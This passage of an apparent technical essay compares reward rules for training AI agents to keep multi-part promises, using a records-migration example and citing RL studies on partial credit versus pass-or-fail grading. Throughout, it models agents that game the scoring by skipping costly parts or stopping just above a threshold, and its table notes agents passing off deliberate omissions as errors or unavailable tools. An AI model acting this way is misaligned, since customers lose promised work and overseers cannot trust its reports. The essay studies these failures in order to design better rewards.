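CVR is the content validity ratio, N is the size of the panel and nₑ is the number of members who call the part essential. If four of five members call the check essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. If only two call the guide essential, its ratio is −0.2. Aich and colleagues treat any criterion with a ratio above zero as a core one. A language model played all five experts on each of their panels. Such a panel costs little to run, but it can't reveal what a particular customer had in mind. If the customer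 has said that he needs the records for Monday's invoices, the check is essential however the panel rates it.

### Setting the weights

The weight of a part should reflect how much worse off the creditor would be if the agent did everything else and left that part out. It is tempting to use the agent's effort instead, since effort is what the agent wants to save. The costs from the running example give these weights:

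| Part | Weight by the customer's loss | Cost to the agent | Weight by effort (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the records | 50 | 15 | 28.8 |
| Check the records | 20 | 30 | 57.7 |
| Update the guide | 15 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Notify the staff | 15 | 2 | 3.8 |

On the effort-based sheet, the agent that skipped only the check falls from 80 to 42. An agent that moved and checked the records but neglected the guide and the staff rises from 70 to 87, overtaking the first agent.

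It is better for the weights to measure the customer's loss and for the scoring rule to make skipping the check unprofitable. Effort-based weights would give the agent a reason to do the check under partial credit, because it would earn 57.7 points for effort valued at 30, whereas 20 points are not enough. But the score would no longer reflect what the customer received. An agent could leave the whole staff unaware of the new system and still score 96. The same promise would also have different weights on busy and quiet days, because the value of the agent's effort depends on what else it could have earned that day.

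Sometimes nobody can quantify the loss. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare criteria in pairs and identify the more important one. They run each comparison in both orders and count a preference only if the two results agree. The preferred criterion then counts as, for example, twice as important as the other. If there is no clear preference, the two criteria count as equally important.

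These ratios form a table A, and the weights w are its principal eigenvector, the solution of Aw = λw with the largest possible λ. This means each part's weight is proportional to the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by the ratio between the two parts. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model goes through them again.

Suppose moving the records matters more than everything else, the check matters more than the guide and the notice, and those two matter equally. With a ratio of 2, the weights are about 40, 28, 16 and 16. They reflect the order of importance but not the size of the gaps, because the designer chooses the ratio. A part that matters ten times as much as another still counts as only twice as important when the two are compared. Where the customer's losses are known, they are a better basis for the weights.

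The evidence on how much weights matter in training is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary chat requests, and on one test its win rate rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with their own weights. On medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 38.8% when trained without importance labels and 37.2% when trained with them. Neither group trained on promises. Weights may matter more there, because the parts of a promise can take very different amounts of work, which gives an agent more to gain by choosing the easy ones.

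Experts also get weights wrong. Aich and colleagues could compare the weights with a panel's votes in 48 expert-written lists for agent tasks, and in 10 of them the weights tended to run against the panel's view of what was essential. (The panel was again a language model, so some of the errors may be its own.)

### Trivial parts and double counting

Yang and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when a list of criteria has too many minor items. One answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. If every criterion has equal weight, the wrong answer scores higher.

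The same can happen to the migration. Suppose a designer divides the guide into five small parts and the staff notice into another five, such as the subject line and the spelling. The sheet now has twelve parts. If they all count equally, an agent that skips the check scores 92.

Labels such as "essential" don't prevent this by themselves. Gunjal and colleagues used a weighted sum that gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional criteria together outweigh an essential one. A designer can avoid the problem by first giving the staff notice its 15 points and then dividing them among the smaller items.

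Aich and colleagues measure how much of the full score a response keeps when it fails only the core criterion with the least weight. The average for the expert-written lists was 95%. In the migration, an agent that skips the check keeps 80% if the check is essential, which is lower but still generous.

Double counting is harder to spot. "The records are in the new system" and "staff can find the records in the new system" look like two parts, but an agent that moves the records properly will usually get credit for both, and one that doesn't will get credit for neither. To check for double counting, the designer can ask whether the agent could do one without the other, and whether the customer would then suffer a separate loss.

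Scores from past attempts can help find overlapping criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria meant to measure different things had an average correlation of about 0.60 over 210 attempts. A high correlation is a reason to reread two criteria, but it doesn't prove that they are duplicates, because a capable agent tends to do well on all criteria. The same analysis found that each of the five still added some information.

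*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes instructions for language models that write such lists. The instructions prohibit vague overall criteria and penalizing the same error more than once. They also recommend using fewer criteria that every decent response will meet, or giving those criteria less weight. The last recommendation suits a list meant to rank responses but is wrong for a promise. Nearly every attempt may move the records, but the customer would still lose the most from an attempt that didn't. Keeping the full 50 points for moving them does no harm under partial credit, because a part that every attempt completes adds the same amount to every reward, and the training program removes that amount when it subtracts the average.

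### Fixing the sheet in advance

A grader who writes the scoring sheet after seeing the work may fit it to the result. If someone compares the records on Saturday and finds no errors, the check will look unimportant, and the grader may give it only 5 points. Attempts that skipped the check would then earn nearly full reward whenever the records happened to be intact. The agent could not have known on Friday that they were, so its grade should depend on how much the check mattered then.

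Training must also use the same sheet for every attempt at the same promise, because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Yang and colleagues set their weights from the question and the list of criteria alone, before any scoring, and use the same weights for every response. If the sheet changed between attempts, two scores of 80 could stand for different amounts of work. Once the agent has made the promise, only a valid release or an agreed change should alter the sheet. A designer who discovers a mistake in it can correct it for the whole group and rescore every attempt.

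Shan and Shao point out that a judge may apply the same wording differently as the agent's work changes, or as the designer retrains the judge. They propose periodically rescoring a set of old responses, so that a falling correlation with the original scores reveals the shift. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

### Adding up the parts or asking for one score

Once the sheet is finished, the grader can judge each part separately and use the weights to combine the results, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. Or it can ask a language model for a single overall rating, which they call implicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation did better on their medical and scientific questions. They describe fixed weights as potentially brittle but say the choice of method depends on the application.

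A judge that reads everything together may notice a fault that the list left out, such as the agent moving every record into another customer's account. But a single rating makes it hard to confirm that the judge ignored a part the customer had waived, or gave the check its proper weight.

The sum also loses information, because an agent that forgets the guide and one that forgets the staff notice both score 85. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to avoid such ties with a method from educational testing. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones, then infer the overall quality that best explains which criteria a response met. On four sets of questions, models trained this way met an average of 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on the weighted sum.

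Their method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality. This is plausible for an exam, where a good answer to a hard question is evidence of general ability. The assumption fits a promise badly, because the agent owes each part separately. If an agent promised to carry out a migration and tell the staff about it, a flawless migration would not be evidence that anyone told the staff.

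The weighted sum is therefore the better starting point for promises, provided the grader keeps the finding for each part next to the total. A second judge can still read the whole job and report anything missing from the list, and the designer can add those items to the sheets for later promises.

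## Choosing a scoring rule

Once the parts and weights are settled, the designer needs a rule for turning the findings into a reward. A simple way to compare rules is to work out what an agent would do if it always chose whatever left it best off. This assumes that the agent knows the rule, the weights and how much effort each option takes, and that the grader never makes a mistake. Real agents aren't like this, but the exercise shows which behaviour each rule most encourages.

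If the agent does a set of parts A, it receives the score S(A) and bears their total cost C(A). It picks the set with the highest net reward:

N(A) = S(A) − C(A)

The migration has four parts, so there are 16 possible sets of parts, few enough to compare by hand. The move has a weight of 50 and a cost of 15, the check has a weight of 20 and a cost of 30, the user guide has a weight of 15 and a cost of 5, and the staff notice has a weight of 15 and a cost of 2.

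### Pass-or-fail grading and partial credit

Pass-or-fail grading gives zero for anything short of the whole job, so the agent's only sensible options are to do everything, for 100 − 52 = 48 points, or to do nothing, for 0. It therefore does everything, including the check.

Now suppose that on Friday the agent's own task becomes more valuable, and the agent must give up 90 points rather than 30 to do the check. It would give up 112 points to do the whole job, so keeping the promise would leave it 12 points worse off, and it does nothing. The customer goes without the move, the guide and the staff notice, although the agent would have given up only 22 points to do all three. The agent stops doing the job when it would have to give up more than 100 points in total, which happens here when the check takes more than 78.

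The agent can also give up halfway. Suppose it has moved the records and then discovers that it can't open the originals. It can no longer get the full score, so it would lose 7 points by updating the guide and telling the staff, and earn nothing for doing so. If it stops there, the staff will arrive on Monday without knowing that their records have moved.

Economists have found similar collapses in models of human work. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied incentives for an agent with several tasks, such as a manager overseeing several projects. They describe the best incentive schemes in their model as generally "fragile", because a small change in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse.

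Partial credit doesn't have this weakness. The net reward is the sum of weight minus cost for each part done, so the agent can decide about each part separately. The agent gains 35 points from the move, 10 from the guide and 13 from the staff notice, but would lose 10 on the check. It skips the check, scores 80 and nets 58, compared with 48 for the whole job. It would do the same three parts if the check cost 90.

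The agent skips the check whenever the check's cost is above 20. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained to give medical advice, describes the same problem. Under a weighted sum, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model can't reliably do, while the reminder is very easy to give, so maximizing expected reward does not favor the decision.

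### Where to set a threshold

Under threshold grading, the agent looks for the cheapest set of parts that reaches the bar. The result depends heavily on where the designer puts it:

| Bar | What the agent does | Cost | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Moves the records | 15 | 85 |
| 65 | Moves the records and notifies the staff | 17 | 83 |
| 80 | Everything except the check | 22 | 78 |
| 85 | Everything except the guide | 47 | 53 |
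| 90 | Everything | 52 | 48 |

With the threshold at 80, threshold grading is worse than partial credit for anyone who wants the check done. The agent does the same three parts in both cases, but under threshold grading it also gets the 20 points for the check it skipped. Skipping the check therefore leaves it 30 points better off than doing the whole job, compared with 10 under partial credit.

Raising the bar to 85 makes the agent do the check but leads it to skip the guide. It can't reach 85 without the check, but it can still leave out either of the two small parts, and skipping the guide saves more than skipping the staff notice. Any bar above 85 is the same as pass-or-fail grading. The choice of bar therefore determines which of the customer's needs the agent will neglect, and a designer who doesn't work through the combinations may make that choice by accident.

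In some settings, a threshold is the best available contract. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, found that under general conditions an investor should pay a manager a fixed bonus if the portfolio's return exceeds a set level. But a money manager chooses only how hard to work and how much risk to take, and the market determines the rest. The migration agent decides directly which parts to do, so it can do just enough to pass and then stop.

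### Substantial performance with a deduction

The legal rule can also serve as a reward. The agent gets no points if an essential part is missing. Otherwise it gets 100 points minus a deduction for whatever it left out. We assume for now that the customer has no urgent plans for the records, so the move is essential and the check is not.

The deduction for skipping the check depends on which of the courts' two measures the designer adopts. Under the difference in value, the measure used in Kent's case, the deduction is the check's weight of 20 points. An agent that skips the check then nets 100 − 20 − 22 = 58, the same as under partial credit, and full performance still nets 48.

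In *Hoenig*, the owner of the flat could deduct the cost of fixing the furniture. Suppose the customer can have someone else do the check for the equivalent of 30 points, and the scoring rule deducts that amount. An agent that skips the check now nets 100 − 30 − 22 = 48, the same as for the whole job, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other. If the designer deducts another 10 points for deliberately skipping the check, skipping it nets 38 and doing the whole job becomes the best choice.

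In general, the agent gains

c − d − s

by skipping a non-essential part, where c is the cost it saves, d the deduction and s the surcharge for a deliberate omission. The designer needs this to be negative. With the deduction at 30, any surcharge above zero is enough. With the deduction at 20, the surcharge has to exceed 10. It also has to be higher if the grader recognises only some deliberate omissions, since a surcharge of 10 that the agent pays half the time is worth only 5 on average.

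A tie may be acceptable in court, because an owner who is allowed to keep back the cost of a repair can use that money to hire someone else. It isn't acceptable in training, because taking 30 points from an agent gives the customer nothing and leaves his records unchecked. That is a good reason to add the surcharge.

Deducting only the cost of repair can also leave the agent with no reason to do the small parts. If the customer could have the guide updated for 5 points and the staff told for 2, the agent would be indifferent about doing either. If he could get them done for fewer points than the agent would need, the agent would leave them to him, although he loses 15 points of value for each one left undone. Deducting the lost value or the cost of repair, whichever is larger, is safer. For the migration, the deductions would be 30 points for the check and 15 for each of the small parts.

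The deduction still needs a limit. Suppose the check costs 90 points whoever does it. An agent that skips it and loses 90 points ends up at −12, the same as if it had done the whole job, so it does nothing, just as it would under pass-or-fail grading. The courts' exception for grossly disproportionate repairs would prevent this by limiting the deduction to the lost value, since a customer would hardly pay 90 for a check worth 20 to him. If the designer deducts 20 and adds the surcharge of 10, the agent nets 48 by doing the other three parts, and the customer gets most of what he wanted. A judge can decide case by case which repairs are grossly disproportionate, but the designer of a training program has to set a number, such as a deduction of no more than twice the lost value.

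A deduction also works only if the agent can't earn the points back elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* warns that a model can offset a deduction by adding more material that earns points. A grading sheet for a promise should therefore give no credit for things the agent never promised, such as an unrequested dashboard.

### Grouping the move with the check

A designer who considers an unchecked migration worthless can put the move and the check in a conjunctive group, which earns credit only if the agent does both. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defines a group's finding as the product of the findings for its members, and its weight as the sum of their weights. If s₁ is the finding for the move and s₂ for the check, the score is

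S = 70 × s₁s₂ + 15s₃ + 15s₄

where s₃ and s₄ are the findings for the guide and the staff notice.

This rule works well at the original cost. The agent nets 48 by doing everything, 23 by doing only the two small parts, and 8 by skipping only the check. But if the check costs 60, the whole job nets only 18 while the two small parts still net 23, so the agent drops the move along with the check. Doing the whole job is the better choice only while the check costs less than 55.

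The agent's work would then be worse than useless, because it would leave the records in the old system, rewrite the guide for the new one, and tell everyone about a move that never took place. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticises ordinary weighted sums for this kind of error, because they treat criteria as unordered and ignore how one depends on another. If the guide and the staff notice earned credit only when the records were in the new system, the agent would do the whole job at a check cost of 60, because it could get at most 18 points otherwise.

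Some economic research supports grouping. In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) considered a worker who can easily substitute one activity for another and an employer who needs them together. They concluded that the contract has to make the activities complementary for the worker too, by offering large rewards only for success at several of them. The check and the move are complementary for the customer if unchecked records are of no use. The staff notice has some value by itself once the records have moved, so there is less reason to include it in the group.

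### Mixed rules

A designer can also combine two rules. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a model to follow complicated instructions and tried, among other rewards, an equal mixture of pass-or-fail grading and the fraction of criteria met. With the weights of the migration, the mixture is

S = ½ × (pass-or-fail score) + ½ × (partial credit)

An agent that does everything still gets 100 points. One that skips the check gets 0 from the first half and 40 from the second, so it nets 18 instead of the 48 it would net by doing everything. The mixture in effect halves the value of every part and adds a bonus of 50 for finishing. If the check takes effort worth 90 points, the agent gives up the bonus but still does the other three parts.

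This compromise looks attractive, but halving the weights weakens the incentive to do part of the work. Once the agent has given up on the bonus, the guide earns it only 7.5 points, and it would drop the guide on any day when the effort outweighed that reward. In He and colleagues' training runs, the mixture did worse overall than pass-or-fail grading. But they tested the models by counting answers that met every criterion, which favours a reward based on the same standard.

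The worst score can also be negative. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives a fixed reward of −0.5 to any run that hits the length limit before finishing. It scores finished runs against a list of criteria and subtracts 0.6 if the model left its reasoning empty.

Suppose pass-or-fail grading gave −50 for a broken promise instead of 0. With the check at 90, the agent would lose 12 points by keeping its promise and 50 by breaking it, so it would do the whole job. But an agent that could foresee the loss would do better by declining to promise, which earns 0. A negative score makes promises more reliable but probably less common.

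We can now compare the rules at three prices for the check. The deduction of 40 in the table is the surcharge plus the cost of having someone else do the check, so it stays the same when the agent's time becomes more valuable.

| Rule | Check costs 30 | Check costs 60 | Check costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | Everything | Everything | Nothing |
| Partial credit | All but the check | All but the check | All but the check |
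| Threshold at 80 | All but the check | All but the check | All but the check |
| Threshold at 85 | All but the guide | All but the guide | Nothing |
| Deduction of 40 | Everything | All but the check | All but the check |
| Move and check grouped | Everything | Guide and staff notice | Guide and staff notice |
| Half pass-or-fail, half partial credit | Everything | A tie between everything and all but the check | All but the check |

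Of these rules, only the deduction and the mixture lead the agent to do the whole job at the original cost and still deliver the other three parts when the check becomes too expensive. Pass-or-fail grading is better at a cost of 60, because the agent still does the check. The best rule for a customer depends on how often the agent's costs rise that far and whether the customer prefers an unchecked migration to none.

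### When the agent tries and fails

Suppose a promise has ten equally weighted parts and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. Under partial credit, its average score is 90 out of 100. Under pass-or-fail grading, its average is about 35, because the chance that it completes all ten parts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One grader could therefore report that the agent does 90% of what it promises, while another reports that the same agent breaks about two out of three promises.

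If an agent completes each of a job's ten parts 90% of the time, how often it completes all ten depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If all the failures come from one cause, such as an outage that ruins the whole job, it completes all ten parts 90% of the time. If every attempt misses exactly one part, and each part is equally likely to be missed, it never completes all ten.

A model can have a high average score even when most of its answers fail at least one criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports on a small model trained on instructions with an average of 7.4 criteria each. Its mean score in training was around 0.8. On separate test prompts, 21 of 81 answers met every criterion at first, and 30 did later. The comparison is rough because the training score and the test results come from different prompts.

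Unreliability also changes what the agent should attempt. If it has a 90% chance at each of the four parts of the migration, it completes the whole job 66% of the time. Under pass-or-fail grading it can expect 66 − 52 = 14 points, and the job is still worth doing. With an 80% chance at each part, it succeeds only 41% of the time and can expect to lose 11 points, so it does nothing. Under partial credit the same agent would do its usual three parts and expect a net 42. (These figures assume that it can't tell during the job whether a part has failed.)

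The rules also differ in how much they reward an agent for becoming more reliable. In a conjunctive group, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the gain from improving one part depends on how likely the agent is to complete the rest. If the outcomes are independent and pᵢ is the chance of completing part i, then

gain in expected score per unit of pᵢ = W × (product of the other parts' chances)

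where W is the weight of the group. Pass-or-fail grading treats the whole promise as one group with a weight of 100.

If an agent has a 90% chance of keeping each part of the ten-part promise and raises one of those chances to 100%, its expected score rises by 3.9 points under pass-or-fail grading and by 1 point under partial credit. If it starts with a 50% chance at every part and raises one to 60%, it gains about 0.02 points under pass-or-fail grading and still 1 point under partial credit. The two rules reward an improvement equally when the chance at each of the other parts is about 77%. Pass-or-fail grading therefore gives a stronger incentive than partial credit to an agent that already does most things right, but it gives a weaker agent almost nothing for a small improvement.

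### An economic model of workers with several tasks

The agent that skips the check under partial credit behaves like the workers in an economic model. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone who divides effort among several tasks. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

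In the model, the employer pays a basic wage plus a rate for each measured result. The worker puts more effort into a task until the added burden of another unit equals the rate he would earn for it. The partial-credit agent makes the same comparison for each whole part and does the parts whose credit outweighs the burden of doing them.

Now suppose the employer can measure basic skills but not thinking skills. In the simplest case, where the worker doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best rate for the measured task is

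α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort he withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit he puts into the measured one. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and the ratio is one half, the employer should pay a rate of 4 instead of 10. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best rate is zero or negative.

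Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure the completion date but not the builder's attention to detail. A bonus for speed would draw the builder away from careful work, so a fixed price may be better. This depends on their assumption that people willingly do a certain amount of work without extra pay. The migration agent can earn reward from its own task, and if keeping the promise did not affect its reward, it would do none of the four parts.

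The agent's situation also differs from the teacher's, because the grader in the example can see whether the agent did the check. The agent skips the check because 20 points are too few. In practice, a check may both carry too few points and be hard for the grader to see. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that a criterion's influence on the reward is its weight multiplied by its gain, the difference between the judge's average score when a response meets the criterion and when it doesn't. If a judge gives the check 0.9 on average when the agent did it and 0.4 when it didn't, a weight of 20 has the effect of a weight of 10. With yes-or-no findings from one small judge model, the gain averaged 0.71 but varied widely between criteria.

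Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the theory to AI agents directly. They gave each aspect of the work an effective weight:

λr + (1 − λ)w

Here w is the aspect's value to the designer, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. If the grading sheet omits the check, r is zero, so with λ at 0.8, a check worth 20 has an effective weight of only 4. Such an agent provably puts too little effort into the ungraded aspects and may abandon some of them completely. The proof assumes that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing a sum of this kind, so it can't establish that trained models do.

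In the older model, Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can encourage a task either by paying more for it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. The designer can therefore leave the scoring rule unchanged. In the migration, the agent's own task competes with the promised work. If the designer halves the reward for that task while a promise is due, the agent gives up 15 instead of 30 by doing the check. Partial credit is then enough to get everything done, and the weights can still reflect the customer's loss. However, the agent will neglect its own task more, which may matter to somebody else.

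Employers can also separate tasks. In one model of employment, it is best to give the tasks hardest to measure to one worker and the easiest to another. A developer could assign the check to a second agent with no competing work, although the first agent would still owe the customer the result.

### What training may not find

These calculations describe the objective, which only partly determines an agent's behaviour. A rule can give an action the highest score without training ever leading the agent to take it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same reservation about its own argument.

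Training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the agent's attempts. If earlier training has given the model a firm habit of checking its work, every attempt may include the check. The training program then never compares attempts with and without the check, so the habit can survive even under partial credit. If no attempt includes the check, pass-or-fail grading gives every attempt zero and cannot teach the agent to do it.

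The choice also depends on how likely the agent is to succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of keeping each part of a ten-part promise, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain no complete performance, so the agent learns nothing from them under pass-or-fail grading. If the chance is 90% for each part, about 97% of the groups will contain both successes and failures. An agent might therefore need to start with partial credit even if pass-or-fail grading would give it better incentives later.

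The agent in training also never sees a table of weights and costs. It learns one set of habits from many different promises, and a habit that works well on average may be wrong for a particular one. The check costs 30 on one day and 5 on another, but an agent that can't tell the days apart may learn to skip it on both. It will learn about the cost only if its training reward includes what it earned on its own task.

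A designer can still use the calculations to decide what to look for in the agent's results:

| Rule | What it rewards | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | Finishing the whole job | The agent abandons the job when it becomes too expensive or one part fails | Many promises with nothing done, or with no work after the first failure |
| Partial credit | Each part whose weight exceeds its cost | The agent skips expensive parts | A high average score with the same part missing again and again |
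| Threshold | The cheapest way to reach the bar | The agent stops at the bar | Scores by weight that cluster just above the bar |
| Deduction by lost value | Non-essential parts whose value exceeds their cost | The agent treats the deduction as a price for skipping | More omissions on days when its own task pays well |
| Deduction by cost of repair | Parts the agent can do more cheaply than others can | Ties, and omission of parts that others can do cheaply | Easy but useful parts missing, with no clear pattern |
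| Deduction with a surcharge for deliberate omissions | Full performance, if the two together exceed the saving | The agent makes omissions look accidental | More reports of errors and unavailable tools |
| Conjunctive group | Finishing the group | The agent drops the whole group when one member is too expensive | Small parts done while the main work is missing |
| Half pass-or-fail, half partial credit | Finishing, with some credit for the rest | Parts lose half their value once the agent gives up the bonus | Full performances alongside some in which several minor parts are missing |

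## What training runs show about near-misses

An agent that does everything in the migration except the check has nearly kept its promise. How near-misses are rewarded matters most early in training, when an agent rarely keeps a whole promise and near-misses may be its best attempts. Several groups of researchers have trained language models with one or both kinds of reward, but they used programming problems, lists of instructions and science questions rather than promises. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about an agent like this one.

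### When every attempt fails

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) works out how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the group has G attempts, then

chance that all attempts fail = (1 − p)^G

With a 5% success rate, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A fairly competent agent can have a success rate this low. If it has a 74% chance of keeping each part of a ten-part promise like the one in the last section, it keeps the whole promise only about 5% of the time.

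Making more attempts per group helps, but slowly. With 16 attempts instead of eight, 44% of the groups still contain no success. The model learns nothing from most groups of eight until its success rate passes about 8%, or about 4% for groups of 16.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a training run in which 85% of the groups gave no training signal at the worst point. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at many stages of training and finds that models did worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of the problems (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation doesn't prove that the missing signal held the models back, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

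Partial credit almost always restores a signal. If the ten parts have equal weights, all eight attempts in the example earn the same score in only about one in 20,000 groups.

But there are other ways to get a signal. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), some training programs detect groups with identical rewards and sample again, while others predict which problems will be uninformative and skip them. Skipping saves computation but doesn't help the model with those problems. A few methods calculate an advantage from how uncertain the model was about each word, even when all the rewards are equal.

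*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) keeps the pass-or-fail reward but makes the task easier by starting each attempt partway through a known solution. The model then finishes the solution, and training updates the model only on the part it wrote. In the migration, a designer could start some attempts with the records already moved, leaving the agent three of the four parts to do.

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) use a program that, when a response meets only some of an instruction's constraints, copies the instruction without the ones the response missed. The response then counts as a success for the copy but still as a failure for the original. They trained on about 16,000 requests with more than five constraints each and report better results than existing methods with less computation.

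For a promise, this would in effect release the agent afterward from whatever it failed to do, but only in a copy of the episode that the customer never sees. An attempt that skipped the check would become a good example of keeping a smaller promise. But if no attempt includes the check, the method can't teach the agent to do it, because every successful copy would leave it out.

Zhang and colleagues chose this approach partly because they distrust averaged scores. Two responses can earn the same average by meeting different constraints, and a response with a higher average may still miss a constraint that the other meets. The training signal from partial credit may therefore be misleading.

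### Partial credit for computer programs

The most thorough test of that possibility comes from code generation, where a programming problem usually comes with a set of tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. These correspond to pass-or-fail grading and partial credit with equal weights.

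They trained three models with GRPO, and one of the three also with RLOO, a similar method that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. The training set had 3,521 problems from two collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, and all other settings stayed the same. On 403 new problems, the models achieved these results:

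| Model and training method | One try: pass-or-fail | One try: partial credit | 16 tries: pass-or-fail | 16 tries: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

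The one-try columns (pass@1) give the chance that a single program passes every test. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of 16 programs does. With one try, partial credit made almost no difference except for Qwen3-4B, which did worse with it. With 16 tries, pass-or-fail grading scored about two points higher in all four comparisons. Some of these gaps may be luck because there were only 403 test problems, but nothing here suggests that partial credit makes a model better at programming.

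In the first model's GRPO run, partial credit took a clear early lead, but pass-or-fail grading caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues think this may be because their version of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which RLOO doesn't do. After that division, a group whose scores run from 70 to 80 can move the model as much as a group whose scores run from 0 to 100, so small differences between failed attempts have a large effect.

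The first model also learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. On 97% of the training problems, either both GRPO versions solved the problem in at least one attempt or neither did. The same was true of 94% of the test problems, of which the version trained with pass-or-fail grading solved 231 and the version trained with partial credit solved 224.

### Why a higher score can point the wrong way

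Li and colleagues ruled out the explanation that programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together, which would make partial credit nearly the same as pass-or-fail. In groups where at least two attempts had different scores, 47.2% of the scores lay strictly between 0 and 1, and more than three quarters of these groups had at least three different scores. Since partial credit provided plenty of signal, they next examined the direction of that signal.

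They took 392 problems that their model had failed in all 16 attempts and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. They applied one small training step based on the 16 failed attempts and measured whether their model had become more likely to write the correct program. The likelihood hardly changed under partial credit, and it couldn't change under pass-or-fail grading because every attempt had scored zero. When they added a correct solution to the group of attempts, both grading methods made the correct program noticeably more likely.

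The test looks at only one step, and small effects can accumulate over hundreds of steps. It also tracks only one correct program, so it could miss progress towards a different solution. But its findings fit the final results, and when the researchers repeated the test for individual attempts, they found a plausible cause. In many groups, some attempts pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away, so the effects largely cancelled out.

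In one example, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers into one enormous product, then divided it by each number. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, but no small correction would make that approach fast enough. Another attempt had a logical error and passed fewer tests, although it was closer to a working solution. Partial credit made the first approach more likely and the second less likely.

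To see how common this was, the researchers had a language model compare the failed programs with the correct one and sort them into those that needed only small repairs and those that took a wrong approach, such as a different algorithm or a guess that happened to suit the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had failures of both kinds. In 36.5% of these, the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable program.

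They also found that in 57% of the 392 problems, training encouraged at least one wrong approach while discouraging at least one repairable program. That figure fell to as little as 21.5% when the judge model or its instructions changed. The 36.5% figure was more stable, ranging from 28.8% to 37.4%. Partial scores were therefore a poor guide in about a third of the mixed groups and not obviously misleading in the rest.

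The same thing could happen in the migration. Suppose one attempt moves the records and deletes the originals as it goes, then updates the guide and notifies the staff. It scores 80, but nobody can ever check the records against the originals. Another attempt moves the records, keeps the originals and compares nine tenths of them before it runs out of time. It scores 50, because the check is incomplete and the guide and the staff notice are missing. Partial credit favours the first attempt, even though it would have to change how it moves the records to keep the promise, while the second needs only more time.

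Li and colleagues tried two remedies on the first model. Giving harder tests more weight resulted in 40.4% with one try and 55.3% with 16. Training with partial credit for the first 256 steps and pass-or-fail grading for the remaining 512 resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as pass-or-fail grading alone. The first remedy imitated a method whose details are not public, so a better version may exist. They also didn't tune the training settings separately for each reward.

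### When the model never succeeds at first

The two-stage approach worked much better in an earlier study. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented programming puzzles based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They wrote a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in training. Qwen3-4B produced no complete solutions to one family of puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

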